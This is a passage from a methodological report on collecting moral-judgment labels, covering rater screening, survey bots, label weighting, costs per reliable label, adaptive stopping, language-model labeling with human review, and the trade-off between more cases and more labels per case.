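Screening raters on hard cases can shift the results as well as shrink the sample. In the earlier example, 80% of people think the nurse did wrong. Her critics are confident and swap labels only 5% of the time, while her defenders are hesitant and swap 30% of the time. If these rates also hold for the six hard cases that the project repeats, critics give the same label both times on 90.5% of repeats and defenders on 58%. The four-of-six rule then excludes 1.4% of the critics and half of the defenders. Among the remaining raters, 89% think the nurse did wrong, and the share of "wrong" labels rises from 82% to 88%, further from the true 80%.

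The excluded defenders may have thought hardest about the case, since inconsistent answers in the kidney studies were also the slower ones.

A screen can also change who is in the sample. In Jenke and King's surveys, the flip rate was 11 percentage points lower in the oldest age group than in the youngest, so excluding inconsistent people would remove a larger share of the young. Dutta and colleagues' method generally kept more Democrats than Republicans or independents. If age or politics affects the moral verdicts, the screen replaces some random error with systematic error. Researchers can detect this by comparing the excluded raters with the rest, which is a good reason to keep the excluded raters' labels. Rastogi and colleagues kept low-quality raters in the published dataset but left them out of the main results.

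Easy cases avoid most of this bias, because people who hesitate over the nurse do not hesitate over the dented car.

### Careless raters and chatbots that pass

A worker who marks every case containing the word "lie" as wrong, or who marks every case as acceptable, will never contradict himself, however often the project repeats its cases. Rastogi and colleagues recognized that a rater who always clicks "not harmful" passes both their harmless test images and their consistency check. So they flagged people who chose that answer more than 35 times in about 50 images, and read the flagged raters' answers and comments because some people sincerely find few images harmful.

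Some raters may follow a keyword rule, such as marking any case that contains the word "lie" as wrong. Pairs of contrasting cases can expose this. "A man decides to lie down after lunch" contains the word but describes nothing wrong, while a matching case might describe a fraud without using the word. A rater who gets both wrong is probably scanning for keywords. Because these questions are meant to have known answers, the cases must be easy enough that no sincere person would disagree about them.

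Automated respondents are a newer problem, and a strict consistency rule would favor them over people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials and kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would fit them. Repeated items would not catch such a program. Even without such a record, language models are often more consistent than people. When Jenke and King had Claude simulate 1,500 respondents, its flip rates were well below the human ones, and the language models in Somani's study were fully consistent on 9 to 11 of the 12 repeated pairs. The problem may also be getting worse, since *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly repeated themselves between 2024 and 2026, although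 it studied open-ended text and not verdicts.

A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, where Hendrycks and colleagues recruited workers for ETHICS. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Repeated items would catch most of the flagged responses, which the researchers concluded came from older scripts that fill in forms at random.

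The survey company Prolific funded that study and employs its lead author. Prolific's detection tool identified all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check this claim without access to the tool. In a reply to Westwood, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behavior over time. Their distinction is still sound, and it suggests that protection against chatbots has to come mainly from checking who holds an account rather than from checking answers.

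Answers that look like a bot's can also come from people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researcher Litman traced suspicious answers to people abroad who knew little English and took surveys for money. Repeated items would catch raters who guess, but not raters who pass each question to a chatbot.

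### Excluding, down-weighting or correcting

Exclusion gives no weight to a rater with three matches out of six and full weight to one with four, though luck could easily account for the difference. A project can instead give less consistent raters less weight. It could estimate each rater's swap error t from the repeats and set the weight to log((1 − t)/t), the formula for independent raters of known accuracy. This would give anyone with six matches infinite weight, so the project should combine each rater's record with the pool's average.

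For example, it could add twelve imaginary repeats, three of them conflicting, to everyone's record to represent a pool with a 25% flip rate. A rater who matches on all six real repeats then has 3 conflicts in 18, which gives a t of 0.09 and a weight of 2.3. A rater who matches on three has 6 conflicts in 18, which gives a t of 0.21 and a weight of 1.3. A rater who matches on none, such as someone who always clicks the upper button, gets a weight of zero.

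Unlike the Dawid–Skene weights, these weights do not depend on agreement with other raters, so Dora keeps her full weight as long as she applies her minority view consistently. But hesitant people still count for less than confident ones. This is a defect if the goal is to estimate the population's proportions, because everyone should then count equally. It biases the estimate in the same direction as excluding raters does.

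Statistical correction gives every rater equal weight and adjusts the total. Suppose 80% of careful raters think the nurse did wrong, careful raters give the opposite label by mistake 15% of the time, and 5% of the whole pool click at random. About 70% of the labels are then "wrong", and raters give the same label again on 73% of repeats. The swap-error correction estimates 79% from these figures, close to the careful raters' 80%, without identifying the careless raters. But if the nurse's critics are confident and the defenders hesitant, correction moves the estimate further from the true share, as exclusion does.

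Jenke and King recommend combining the methods. Researchers first filter out people who answer too fast to have read the question, preferably judging speed on a few warm-up questions so that the filter does not depend on the answers under study. For their candidate tables, Jenke and King set the limit at six seconds. Researchers then measure the flip rate among the remaining people and, where appropriate, correct for it. Those who filter must either say that their results apply only to the people who remain or make up for the missing groups, for instance by recruiting more people from those groups. Jenke and King also let everyone finish and pay everyone in full, whatever their answers.

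A project that uses repeated items both to screen raters and to correct for swap error should use separate repeats for each purpose. If it excludes raters who match on fewer than four of six hard cases, the remaining raters will look more consistent on those six cases than they really are. For careful raters with a true flip rate of 25%, the flip rate among those who pass is only 19%, and the estimated swap error falls from 0.15 to 0.11. The project can instead screen raters on easy cases, then base the correction on hard cases repeated for everyone who passes.

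## What one reliable label costs

A reliable label here means a combined label that matches its target with a stated probability, such as 95%. Its cost includes the case itself and all the labels the project pays for, some of which go to repeated items or come from raters who are later excluded:

cost = K + n × c / ((1 − r)(1 − x))

where K is the cost of producing the case, n the number of usable labels it needs, c the price of one answer, r the share of answers spent on repeats, and x the share of answers thrown out with excluded raters.

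### The price of a human label

Keswani and colleagues paid their participants $12 an hour. A session of 60 kidney choices took about 22 minutes, or 22 seconds and 7.3 cents per answer. Twelve of the 60 answers went to repeated pairs, so r was 0.20, and 183 of the 1,410 participants failed attention checks, so x was 0.13. A usable label therefore cost 7.3 / (0.80 × 0.87) = 10.5 cents, not counting platform fees. The study was about inconsistency, so most other projects could spend less on repeats. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar cost for hate speech labels, 8.3 cents each at £9 an hour.

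In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took 8.5 seconds on average to choose on a repeated pair, which would cost less than 3 cents at $12 an hour. The full price is higher because raters also need to be paid for the time they spend reading instructions and moving between pages. Contested pairs took about a quarter longer than obvious ones (9.4 seconds against 7.6), so each label costs more for a hard case, and hard cases also need more labels.

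### How the price rises with difficulty

For a majority vote among independent raters, the number of labels needed is approximately

n ≈ z² p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

where p is the accuracy of one label and z is 1.645 for a 95% chance of a correct vote. The formula requires the expected share of correct labels to exceed one half by 1.645 standard errors. At p = 0.6 it gives 2.71 × 0.24 / 0.01 = 65 labels. The approximation is poor for small votes, so the first three rows of the table use exact probabilities. The last column assumes that someone spends five minutes writing each case at $12 an hour, which makes K $1. Kidney pairs cost almost nothing to produce because a computer fills in the patients' features at random.

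| Label accuracy (p) | Labels for 95% accuracy | Cost of labels | Cost including the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | $0.32 | $1.32 |
| 0.8 | 7 | $0.74 | $1.74 |
| 0.7 | 15 | $1.58 | $2.58 |
| 0.6 | about 65 | $6.80 | $7.80 |
| 0.55 | about 270 | $28 | $29 |

When the chance p that a single label is correct falls from 0.7 to 0.6, its distance from one half is halved and the number of labels needed roughly quadruples. Raising the required accuracy of the verdict from 95% to 99% about doubles the number. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Minority Reports* that, in a large vote, each additional label multiplies the chance of a wrong verdict by about √(4p(1 − p)). This factor is 0.80 at p = 0.8 but 0.98 at p = 0.6, where an extra label removes only 2% of the remaining error.

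Buying better labels can therefore save money. With 80% of people against the nurse and a swap error of 15%, p is 0.71 and the vote needs 15 labels. If better-rested raters cut the swap error to 10%, p would rise to 0.74 and 11 labels would be enough. The project could pay these raters up to 36% more per label and still spend less overall.

### Splitting the error by source

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, helps a project decide whether to spend money on more raters or more wordings. It divides the variance of the scores into a part that comes from real differences between cases and parts that come from each source of error. Each error part is then divided by the number of times the project samples that source. If each case has its own raters,

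reliability = V(case) / (V(case) + V(wording)/k + V(rater)/m + V(residual)/n)

where k is the number of wordings, m the number of raters and n the number of labels on each case.

Suppose the variance between cases is 1. The rater variance is 1.0 and covers both general severity and lasting views about the particular case. The wording variance is 0.2 and measures how far a change of wording moves a case relative to other cases. The residual variance is 1.5 and covers everything else, such as passing moods. These figures are invented, but they show what ten labels can buy:

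| Ten labels from | Wording | Rater | Residual | Total error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters, all given the same wording | 0.2/1 = 0.20 | 1.0/10 = 0.10 | 1.5/10 = 0.15 | 0.45 | 1/1.45 = 0.69 |
| Ten raters, five for each of two wordings | 0.2/2 = 0.10 | 1.0/10 = 0.10 | 1.5/10 = 0.15 | 0.35 | 1/1.35 = 0.74 |
| Five raters who each answer both wordings | 0.2/2 = 0.10 | 1.0/5 = 0.20 | 1.5/10 = 0.15 | 0.45 | 1/1.45 = 0.69 |

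With one wording, adding raters shrinks the last two terms towards zero but leaves the 0.2 unchanged, so reliability can never exceed 1/1.2 = 0.83. Reaching 0.80 takes 50 raters and costs $5.25 per case. With two wordings it takes about 17 raters and costs $1.79, and with four it takes about 13 raters and costs $1.37. A second wording is also cheap to add, because it can be reused for every case in the dataset.

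Having five raters answer both wordings is no better than having ten raters answer one wording, because each rater's leaning affects two labels. But the second answer may cost less, since the rater has already read the case. Under these variances, it is worth buying if it costs less than 43% as much as the first, assuming that raters do not adjust the second answer to match the first.

A project can estimate the variances from a pilot study in which each case has its own small group of raters and every rater answers in two wordings. It then calculates how strongly different pairs of labels vary together across cases. With the figures above:

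- Labels from two raters in two wordings share only the case, so their covariance is 1.0.
- Labels from two raters in the same wording have a covariance of 1.2, and the extra 0.2 is the wording variance.
- Labels from one rater in two wordings have a covariance of 2.0, and the extra 1.0 is the rater variance.
- A single label has a total variance of 3.7, which leaves 1.5 for the residual.

A pilot with only two wordings would give a very poor estimate of the wording variance. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simulated example in which language models rate how appropriately learners of English phrase a request. With four versions of the instructions, the estimated variance in the versions' severity was 0.053, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten versions and having two experts check that they ask for the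 same thing. The variance may also be small. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares three ways of prompting language models and attributes little of the variance in their ratings to the choice of prompt.

If the project only wants to predict answers to "Is it wrong?", the wording variance of 0.2 is part of what it is trying to predict, and ten raters give a reliability of 1.2/1.45 = 0.83. Kishore makes the same distinction for language models, noting that scores averaged over three models measure those models' judgments more reliably than they measure the judgments of capable models in general.

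High reliability can also hide a shared bias. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated models but not into the simulated human raters. The models' average scores still reached a reliability of 0.93 and correlated with the human scores at 0.88. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with answer length.

### Stopping when the answers agree

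A project that buys the same number of labels for every case overpays on the easy ones. The simplest way to save is to stop once the remaining labels can't change the result. A vote among seven raters is settled when four agree. At p = 0.8 this takes 4.9 labels on average, which saves 30%.

Another rule is to stop when one verdict leads by a fixed number of votes. If p is the same for every rater and the two verdicts start out equally likely, the odds that the leading verdict is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵈ, where d is the lead. The total number of votes doesn't matter. A lead of one is never enough for a sensible rule of this kind, as *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows for repeated answers from language models. Such a rule should not stop after a single answer, and a score of two to one is no stronger evidence than one to nil. With a required lead of three:

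| Label accuracy (p) | Average number of labels | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 93% |
| 0.6 | 8.1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 50% |

The rule needs few labels on easy cases but is unreliable on contested ones. Since p is unknown, a score of ten to seven should inspire less confidence than three to nil. Both are leads of three, but the closer score suggests that p is near one half.

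Liao and colleagues tested a more elaborate method on questions about street images, such as whether an object is a human. A professional platform had collected about a million answers from 94 workers, with 5 to 12 answers per question. The researchers replayed these records and used each worker's and image's history to predict whether the next planned answer would disagree with the final majority. They canceled the answer if it probably would and the question already had at least three answers with less than 20% dissent.

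Using predictions to choose which planned answers to cancel removed 35% of them and left more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts unchanged. The platform was already assigning more workers to ambiguous questions, and this saving came on top of that. At the same cost, canceling answers at random changed more verdicts. The saving depended on updating the predictions every hour. With daily updates, only about 13% of answers could be canceled.

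The images were much easier than moral cases. Workers disagreed with the majority in only 4.2% of their answers, and each answer took 0.9 seconds. The nurse's case would get past the 20% limit after three labels only if all three agreed, which happens 38% of the time at p = 0.71. More importantly, the method saves money by not asking people who are likely to dissent. Dora, who sincerely defends comforting lies, would be asked about fewer of them, and the dataset would show more agreement than exists. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting answers can be informative, but use the majority verdict as their standard. At the 35% rate, 9 of 87 workers lost more than half their assignments, so a rater with unusual views could also lose income.

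Simpler stopping rules distort soft labels too. Suppose 80% of raters would label a case "wrong", and the project asks two raters and adds a third only if they disagree. The recorded share of "wrong" labels then averages 83%, because the project stops early when the first two answers match. If the proportions matter, fixing the number of labels in advance is safer.

The greatest danger of adaptive labeling is that a few divided cases use up the budget. Take a dataset of 1,000 cases and require 95% accuracy on each:

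| Cases | Label accuracy (p) | Labels per case | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.9 | 3 | 2,400 |
| 150 | 0.7 | 15 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 0.52 | about 1,700 | 85,000 |

The 50 most divided cases take 95% of the labels. A lead rule would need fewer labels in total, but most would still go to those cases. With a limit of 15 labels per case, the whole dataset needs at most 5,400 labels and costs about $570 instead of $9,400. The project would then mark the unresolved cases as divided and store their label proportions.

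### Language-model labels with human checks

Language models label text far more cheaply than people do. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 5,000 human labels cost $416, while GPT-5.2 labeled about 26,000 comments for $28, or roughly 0.1 cents each. A common approach is to have a model label everything and ask people to check the labels most likely to be wrong.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, had one model label images and short texts and a second model estimate the probability that each label was wrong. People reviewed only the items most likely to be wrong. This saved up to 90% of the human work. On most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained on human labels alone. A different model was usually better at finding errors than the one that had made them. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4o, so current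 models might need less checking on the same tasks.

Savings vary widely by task. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that models cut human work by 27%, 52% and 85% on three kinds of content moderation. With inexpensive locally run models, total costs fell by 25% to 79%. Commercial models cost about a third to a half as much per video as a human label. If such a model had to process every video, a 27% saving in human work would not have covered its cost.

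Raters should give their verdicts before they see the model's. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which raters who were shown a model's labels became more confident but no faster, and tended to defer to the model. A rater who defers adds 10.5 cents to the cost without adding independent information.

Choosing which labels to check is harder for moral cases than for images. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models matched human opinion well when people agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" answers from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, and even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable". A system that sends only the cases on which a model gives mixed answers for human review could therefore miss those on which people disagree. Sending whole categories known to be contested,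 such as comforting lies, along with a random sample of everything else, would be safer.

*HyPAC* (2026) gives a method for dividing items between cheap and expensive labelers that very probably keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. But when people disagree about a moral case, someone must first decide what counts as an error. Human labelers also miss things. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an expert reviewed posts in which models had found much more moral content than human raters had, and agreed with the models in most cases. However, the expert was judging whether the posts expressed moral views, not whether an act was wrong.

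A random sample of human labels can also correct the model's overall bias. The basic method averages the model's labels on all cases, then adds the average difference between human and model labels on the sample. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviews refined versions that remain valid however biased the model is, as long as researchers know each case's chance of being in the human sample. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts usually need to label only 5% to 10% of a collection.

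Suppose a model labels 10,000 cases and people label a random 500 of them, one label each, and 60% of the human labels are "wrong". The human labels alone give a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. If the model matches 90% of them and its mismatches split about equally in both directions, the combined estimate has a margin of 2.8 points. People would have to label 1,200 cases to get that precision without the model. If the model matches only 76%, the gain disappears. That could easily happen with moral cases, because no model can predict one random label on the nurse case more than 71% of the time. Like the swap-error correction, this method corrects only the total.

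### Repeated answers from one model

One model's repeated answers to the same question share its lasting bias, just as one person's do, so a project can't create a cheap panel by asking one model many times. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put 14 kidney choices to each of several models 60 times. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% among a single model's repeated answers, depending on the model. One of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favored patients with fewer dependents, whereas people favored those with more.

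If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the wrong verdict more certain, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out for hard science questions. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a vote among three runs of a Gemini model scored lower than a single ordinary run (77.4 against 78.5) because the runs misread the same scenes in the same way. Telling the model to use different methods may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this on competition mathematics and found that it did not work.

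Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two models and compared their wrong answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of science questions, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so voting still removed about the same share of the remaining errors. On the main mathematics test, voting over eight answers instead of taking one removed about a quarter of them. Voting works there partly because right answers all match while wrong ones can be many different numbers, but on a yes-or-no moral question the wrong answers all match too.

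Using several models helps more, up to a point. The panel of nine models was worth about two independent judges, and Kohli found that the first five provided 90% of the independent information. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Errors by GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding a second copy of a smaller model, trained from a different random starting point, increased the effective number of judges in its panel by only 0.11.

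Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent information. A panel of six leading models and five smaller ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, although the vote of the three strongest models was slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). These figures measure agreement with existing human preferences, so they do not show which panel is better at moral questions.

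Generalizability theory can help researchers decide how to use a fixed number of model calls. In Kishore's simulated data, a single call had a reliability of 0.74. Repeating it five times raised this only to 0.78, but giving two versions of the instructions to each of two models, for four calls in total, raised it to 0.88. Model calls are so cheap that human checks make up nearly all of the cost of labeling. Suppose a project has 1,000 cases, makes four model calls for each, and has 15 people label each of 200 contested cases and 80 others chosen at random. The model calls cost about $4 and the human labels $441, for a total 72% below the $1,575 it would cost to have people label everything. If each case also costs $1 to write, the saving on the whole dataset is 44%.

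The 80 random checks show only roughly whether the cheap labels are good enough. If the models' verdict contradicts the human majority on 4 of them, the true disagreement rate among the other uncontested cases could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%.

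## More cases or more labels per case

With a budget of 10,000 labels, a project could label 10,000 cases once each or 2,000 cases five times each. Suppose the target is the majority verdict and the cases have the same mix as the earlier dataset of 1,000, with 80% clear, 15% harder and 5% divided. One label is right 90% of the time on the clear cases, 70% on the harder ones and 52% on the divided ones.

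| Cases | Wrong verdicts with one label each | Wrong verdicts with five labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 14 of 1,600 (1%) |
| Harder | 450 of 1,500 (30%) | 49 of 300 (16%) |
| Divided | 240 of 500 (48%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| All | 1,490 of 10,000 (15%) | 109 of 2,000 (5%) |

The smaller dataset has about a third of the larger one's error rate, but the larger one contains more than four times as many correct verdicts. Collecting five labels per case corrects the verdicts on clear cases but barely improves those on divided ones. The five labels do show which cases are divided, since all five raters agree on such a case only 6% of the time.

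The two plans cost the same only if cases are free. At 10.5 cents per label and $1 per case, 10,000 cases with one label each cost $11,050. The same money buys about 7,250 cases with five labels each, which is 28% fewer cases, compared with 80% fewer if cases are free.

### Sheng and colleagues' experiments

Sheng and colleagues tested how this choice affects trained models. They took 12 standard datasets on subjects such as mushrooms, spam and thyroid disease, in which each item had one of two possible labels. They hid the true labels and generated noisy ones that were right with probability p. They used the noisy labels to train a decision tree, which classifies items through a series of questions about their features. They then checked its predictions against the true labels of the 30% of items they had set aside, and averaged the results of ten runs.

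In one comparison, new items cost nothing. On the mushroom data with p = 0.6, starting from 100 items, buying more labels for those items improved the tree more than labeling new ones. With p = 0.8 and only 50 items to start from, labeling new items helped more. This is because accuracy rises steeply with the first few items and then levels off. Until then, a new item improves the model more than a corrected label does, but afterward mistaken labels are the main obstacle.

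In another comparison, each item cost as much as three labels. An item with five labels cost eight units and an item with one label cost four, so the single-label plan got twice as many items for the same money. At p = 0.6, five labels combined by majority vote still gave more accurate trees on 11 datasets and tied on the twelfth. The advantage grew as items became more expensive relative to labels, and this also held at p = 0.8. In the $1 example above, a case costs as much as 9.5 labels, well above the ratio of three in this comparison, so buying several labels per case should be a better use of the money than buying more cases.

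Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found the same dependence on noise. They wanted to compare poker hands, where the result of a single deal depends on hidden cards and so is an unreliable sign of which hand is stronger. In experiments on handwritten digits with artificial errors, relabeling old examples became more important relative to adding new ones as the error rate rose.

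### Choosing which cases to label again

Giving every item the same number of labels wastes some on items whose verdict is already unlikely to change. Sheng and colleagues therefore compared four rules for deciding which items should get more labels after each had received three, with p = 0.6.

| Which items get more labels | Average accuracy of the trees |
|---|---|
| All items equally | 73.7% |
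| Items whose labels leave the verdict uncertain | 76.4% |
| Items on which trained models are uncertain | 78.8% |
| Items that are uncertain by both measures | 79.5% |

The label-based rule starts by treating every possible share of "wrong" labels as equally likely, then calculates the probability that the current majority is mistaken. That probability is 6% after three labels to none, 31% after two to one, and 24% after ten to seven. After 600 to 400 it is practically zero, so the rule stops buying labels for that item even though the labels it has are still very mixed.

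For the model-based rule, the researchers trained ten trees and looked for items on which their average prediction was close to even. This rule did slightly worse than equal relabeling on two of the datasets, probably because it ignores the labels an item already has. The combined rule multiplies the two uncertainty scores and takes the square root, so an item scores high only if both measures are high. It beat equal relabeling on all 12 datasets. In a follow-up, Ipeirotis and colleagues added two more selection rules, which often did better than the originals.

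### Assumptions that fail for moral labels

Every item in these experiments had the same p, and errors were independent, so enough additional labels would correct any item's label. That isn't true of the misleading and closely divided cases in a moral dataset, and the label-based rule would spend much of the budget on them. Sheng and colleagues list equal difficulty and independent errors among the simplifications that later work should drop.

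The experiments also had true labels to test against, but the test labels in a moral dataset come from people too, often from the same pool and answering the same question as for the training labels. If the wording "Is it wrong?" biases both sets, a model that learns the bias will score better than one that doesn't, and adding cases or labels won't reveal the problem.

The type of model also matters. A decision tree starts training with no information about mushrooms, while a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about deathbeds and lies. The language model's accuracy may therefore level off after fewer cases, which by Sheng and colleagues' reasoning would favor relabeling. But it may also be better at detecting labels that don't fit their cases, which would make single labels less risky.

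### Learning from one label per case

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, developed a way to use that second ability. The Dawid–Skene method estimates raters' error rates from their disagreements with one another. With one label per case there are no disagreements, so it rates everybody as perfect. Khetan and colleagues compare raters with a trained model instead:

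1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Treat the model's predictions as the true answers, and estimate each rater's error rates from disagreements with them.
3. Use these error rates to calculate how likely each answer is for each case, and train the model again on the resulting soft labels.

Two rounds were enough in the experiments. The method works because a model trained on thousands of labels tends to learn what they have in common rather than the random clicks of individual raters.

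They also derived an upper limit on how much the noise can harm the model. For a fixed total number of labels, with k on each case, this limit is proportional to

√k / (1 − 2β)

where β is the average weight that the combined label gives to the wrong answer. Raising k lowers β, but it also leaves fewer cases, which is why √k appears on top. If all raters have the same accuracy p, the expression gives the following values, where lower is better:

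| Label accuracy (p) | 1 label per case | 3 labels | 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.825 | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

According to the formula, one label per case is best when p is 0.825 or higher. The mixed dataset at the start of this section has an average label accuracy of 85%, just above this threshold, while a dataset of cases like the nurse's would be well below it. But the formula only limits how bad the result can be, and in the experiments one label per case was best even at much lower accuracy.

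The researchers simulated 100 workers labeling CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. In one test, about a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest picked at random, so only about 28% of labels were correct. For a fixed total number of labels, the new method did best with one label on each of as many pictures as possible. A model trained on soft labels from the ordinary Dawid–Skene method improved as the number of labels per picture rose from one to five, because that method needs overlapping labels to judge the workers. One label per picture also worked best on ImageNet, with 1.2 million simulated labels, and on MS-COCO, where real workers had labeled the objects in photographs.

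These results depend on conditions that moral datasets may not meet. New pictures were free, and each worker labeled enough of them to reveal a pattern of errors. The simulated workers also differed greatly in quality. If all raters were right 71% of the time, knowing their error rates would not help, because every label would get the same weight. Above all, the method treats disagreement with the model as error. If the model were trained mainly on conventional verdicts, the method would classify Dora, who sincerely defends comforting lies, as an unreliable worker. With only one label per case, nobody could check whether other raters share her view.

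### Recent tests on language models

*REALM* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. During training, the method learns to give less weight to unreliable raters, so the model never memorizes their labels. It kept its advantage over ordinary training on the same noisy labels when the researchers trained five to ten times longer. The tests also show a danger of small datasets. One medical question task had only 450 training examples, and the standard training schedule went through them about 28 times. On that task, every method that used the raw labels got worse with longer training. A project that buys few cases with one label each may therefore end up with both unreliable labels and too few cases.

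Some research suggests spending the budget on hard cases. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained language models on reasoning problems by having them learn from the differences between their successful and failed attempts. Training on the hardest 10% of problems, those the model failed most often, improved performance by up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy ones.

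The same selection would work badly with single moral labels, because a case that a model "fails" may be mislabeled. Suppose 10% of the labels on clear cases are wrong and a model gives the correct verdict on 98% of these cases, with independent errors. The model then contradicts the label on 11.6% of the cases, and the label is wrong in 84% of those contradictions. Training harder on the contradicted cases would mostly teach the model mistakes, but relabeling them would find bad labels efficiently.

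*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that covering more queries worked better than labeling more passages per query when training models to find relevant text for a search query. With a fixed number of labels, one relevant passage for every query gave better rankings than two passages for half of the queries or four for a quarter. This is weaker evidence about repeated labels than it looks, because each additional passage was a new correct answer to the query, whereas an additional moral label is another opinion about the same case.

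The size of the budget matters too. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares ways of dividing money between cheap, less accurate labels and expensive, better ones. Quantity helped most when the budget was small. With $17 to spend, one training method reached 50% accuracy when a cheap label cost 50 cents and 69% when it cost 1 cent. With $4,097, it reached 86% at either price, and the best results came from spending everything on the better labels.

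### How moral datasets spent their labels

Delphi went furthest towards covering more cases, with 1.7 million judgments. Using rules to generate more examples from older labels gave the model more sentences to learn from but added no new human opinions.

Hendrycks and colleagues used repeated labels to filter the scenarios in ETHICS, keeping only those on which people agreed. The forum posts behind the longer scenarios came with far more votes than most projects could pay for, but the 95% agreement rule removed the cases where having so many votes is most informative. This is reasonable for a dataset of clear cases, but a model trained on it learns nothing about where people start to disagree.

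For MM-SCALE, Park and colleagues compromised between more cases and more labels per case. They collected three ratings for each of 21,977 actions set in 8,444 pictured situations, nearly 66,000 ratings in all, and averaged the ratings for each action. The raters, online workers in the United States and Britain, all answered the question "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" on the same five-point scale.

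Agreement between raters was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat this as the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.90 for an average of three ratings and 0.93 for an average of five. Two more ratings per action would have required 44,000 more labels, enough to rate another 14,650 actions three times each. For training, labeling more actions looks like the better use of those labels.

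However, three ratings are not many for comparing actions within the same picture. Park and colleagues took pairs of actions whose ratings clearly differed and compared each rater's ordering with that of the other two. The orderings matched only 72% of the time, or 80% when the researchers left out the actions whose ratings varied most. The overall agreement is higher because it includes comparisons between very different actions, such as returning stolen goods and pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle. The same dataset can have enough labels per case for one use and too few for another.

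The project also used a language model that reads images to decide where raters should take a second look. If the model's rating differed from a rater's by at least one point, the interface asked the rater to confirm their answer. This happened for 5,284 actions, and raters changed their answer on 366 of them, or 6.9%. That percentage is not a flip rate, because raters knew what they had just answered and may have preferred to stand by it. When the model's rating was close to the rater's, the interface asked for a new action to go with the picture, which increased coverage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a different model might have led raters to propose different actions.

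### Cases or raters in a test set

A test set can serve several purposes, and they call for different numbers of labels. Suppose a project wants to know how much harsher or milder a model is than people on average. With N cases and k labels on each, all from different raters, the variance of the estimate is

(V₁ + V₂/k) / N

where V₁ is the variance between cases and V₂ is the variance between labels on the same case. For a budget of B labels, N is B/k and the expression becomes (kV₁ + V₂)/B, which is smallest when k is 1. A new case brings a new label anyway, so it averages out both kinds of variation. If each case costs K and each label costs c, the best number of labels per case is

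k = √(V₂K / (V₁c))

With V₁ = 1, V₂ = 2.5 and labels at 10.5 cents each, this gives about five labels per case if a case costs $1, and one label if it costs 1 cent.

Single labels are also preferable for finding out which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Don't Label Twice* for models that give yes-or-no answers, although the common practice is to collect several labels per case and take a majority vote. Only the cases on which the models disagree help to compare them. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of cases, the better one is right on 55% of these, and p is 0.71.

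| | One label on 10,000 cases | Five labels on 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which the models disagree | 2,000 | 400 |
| Accuracy of the verdict | 71% | 85% |
| Share of verdicts that favor the better model | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| Chance of identifying the better model | 97% | 92% |

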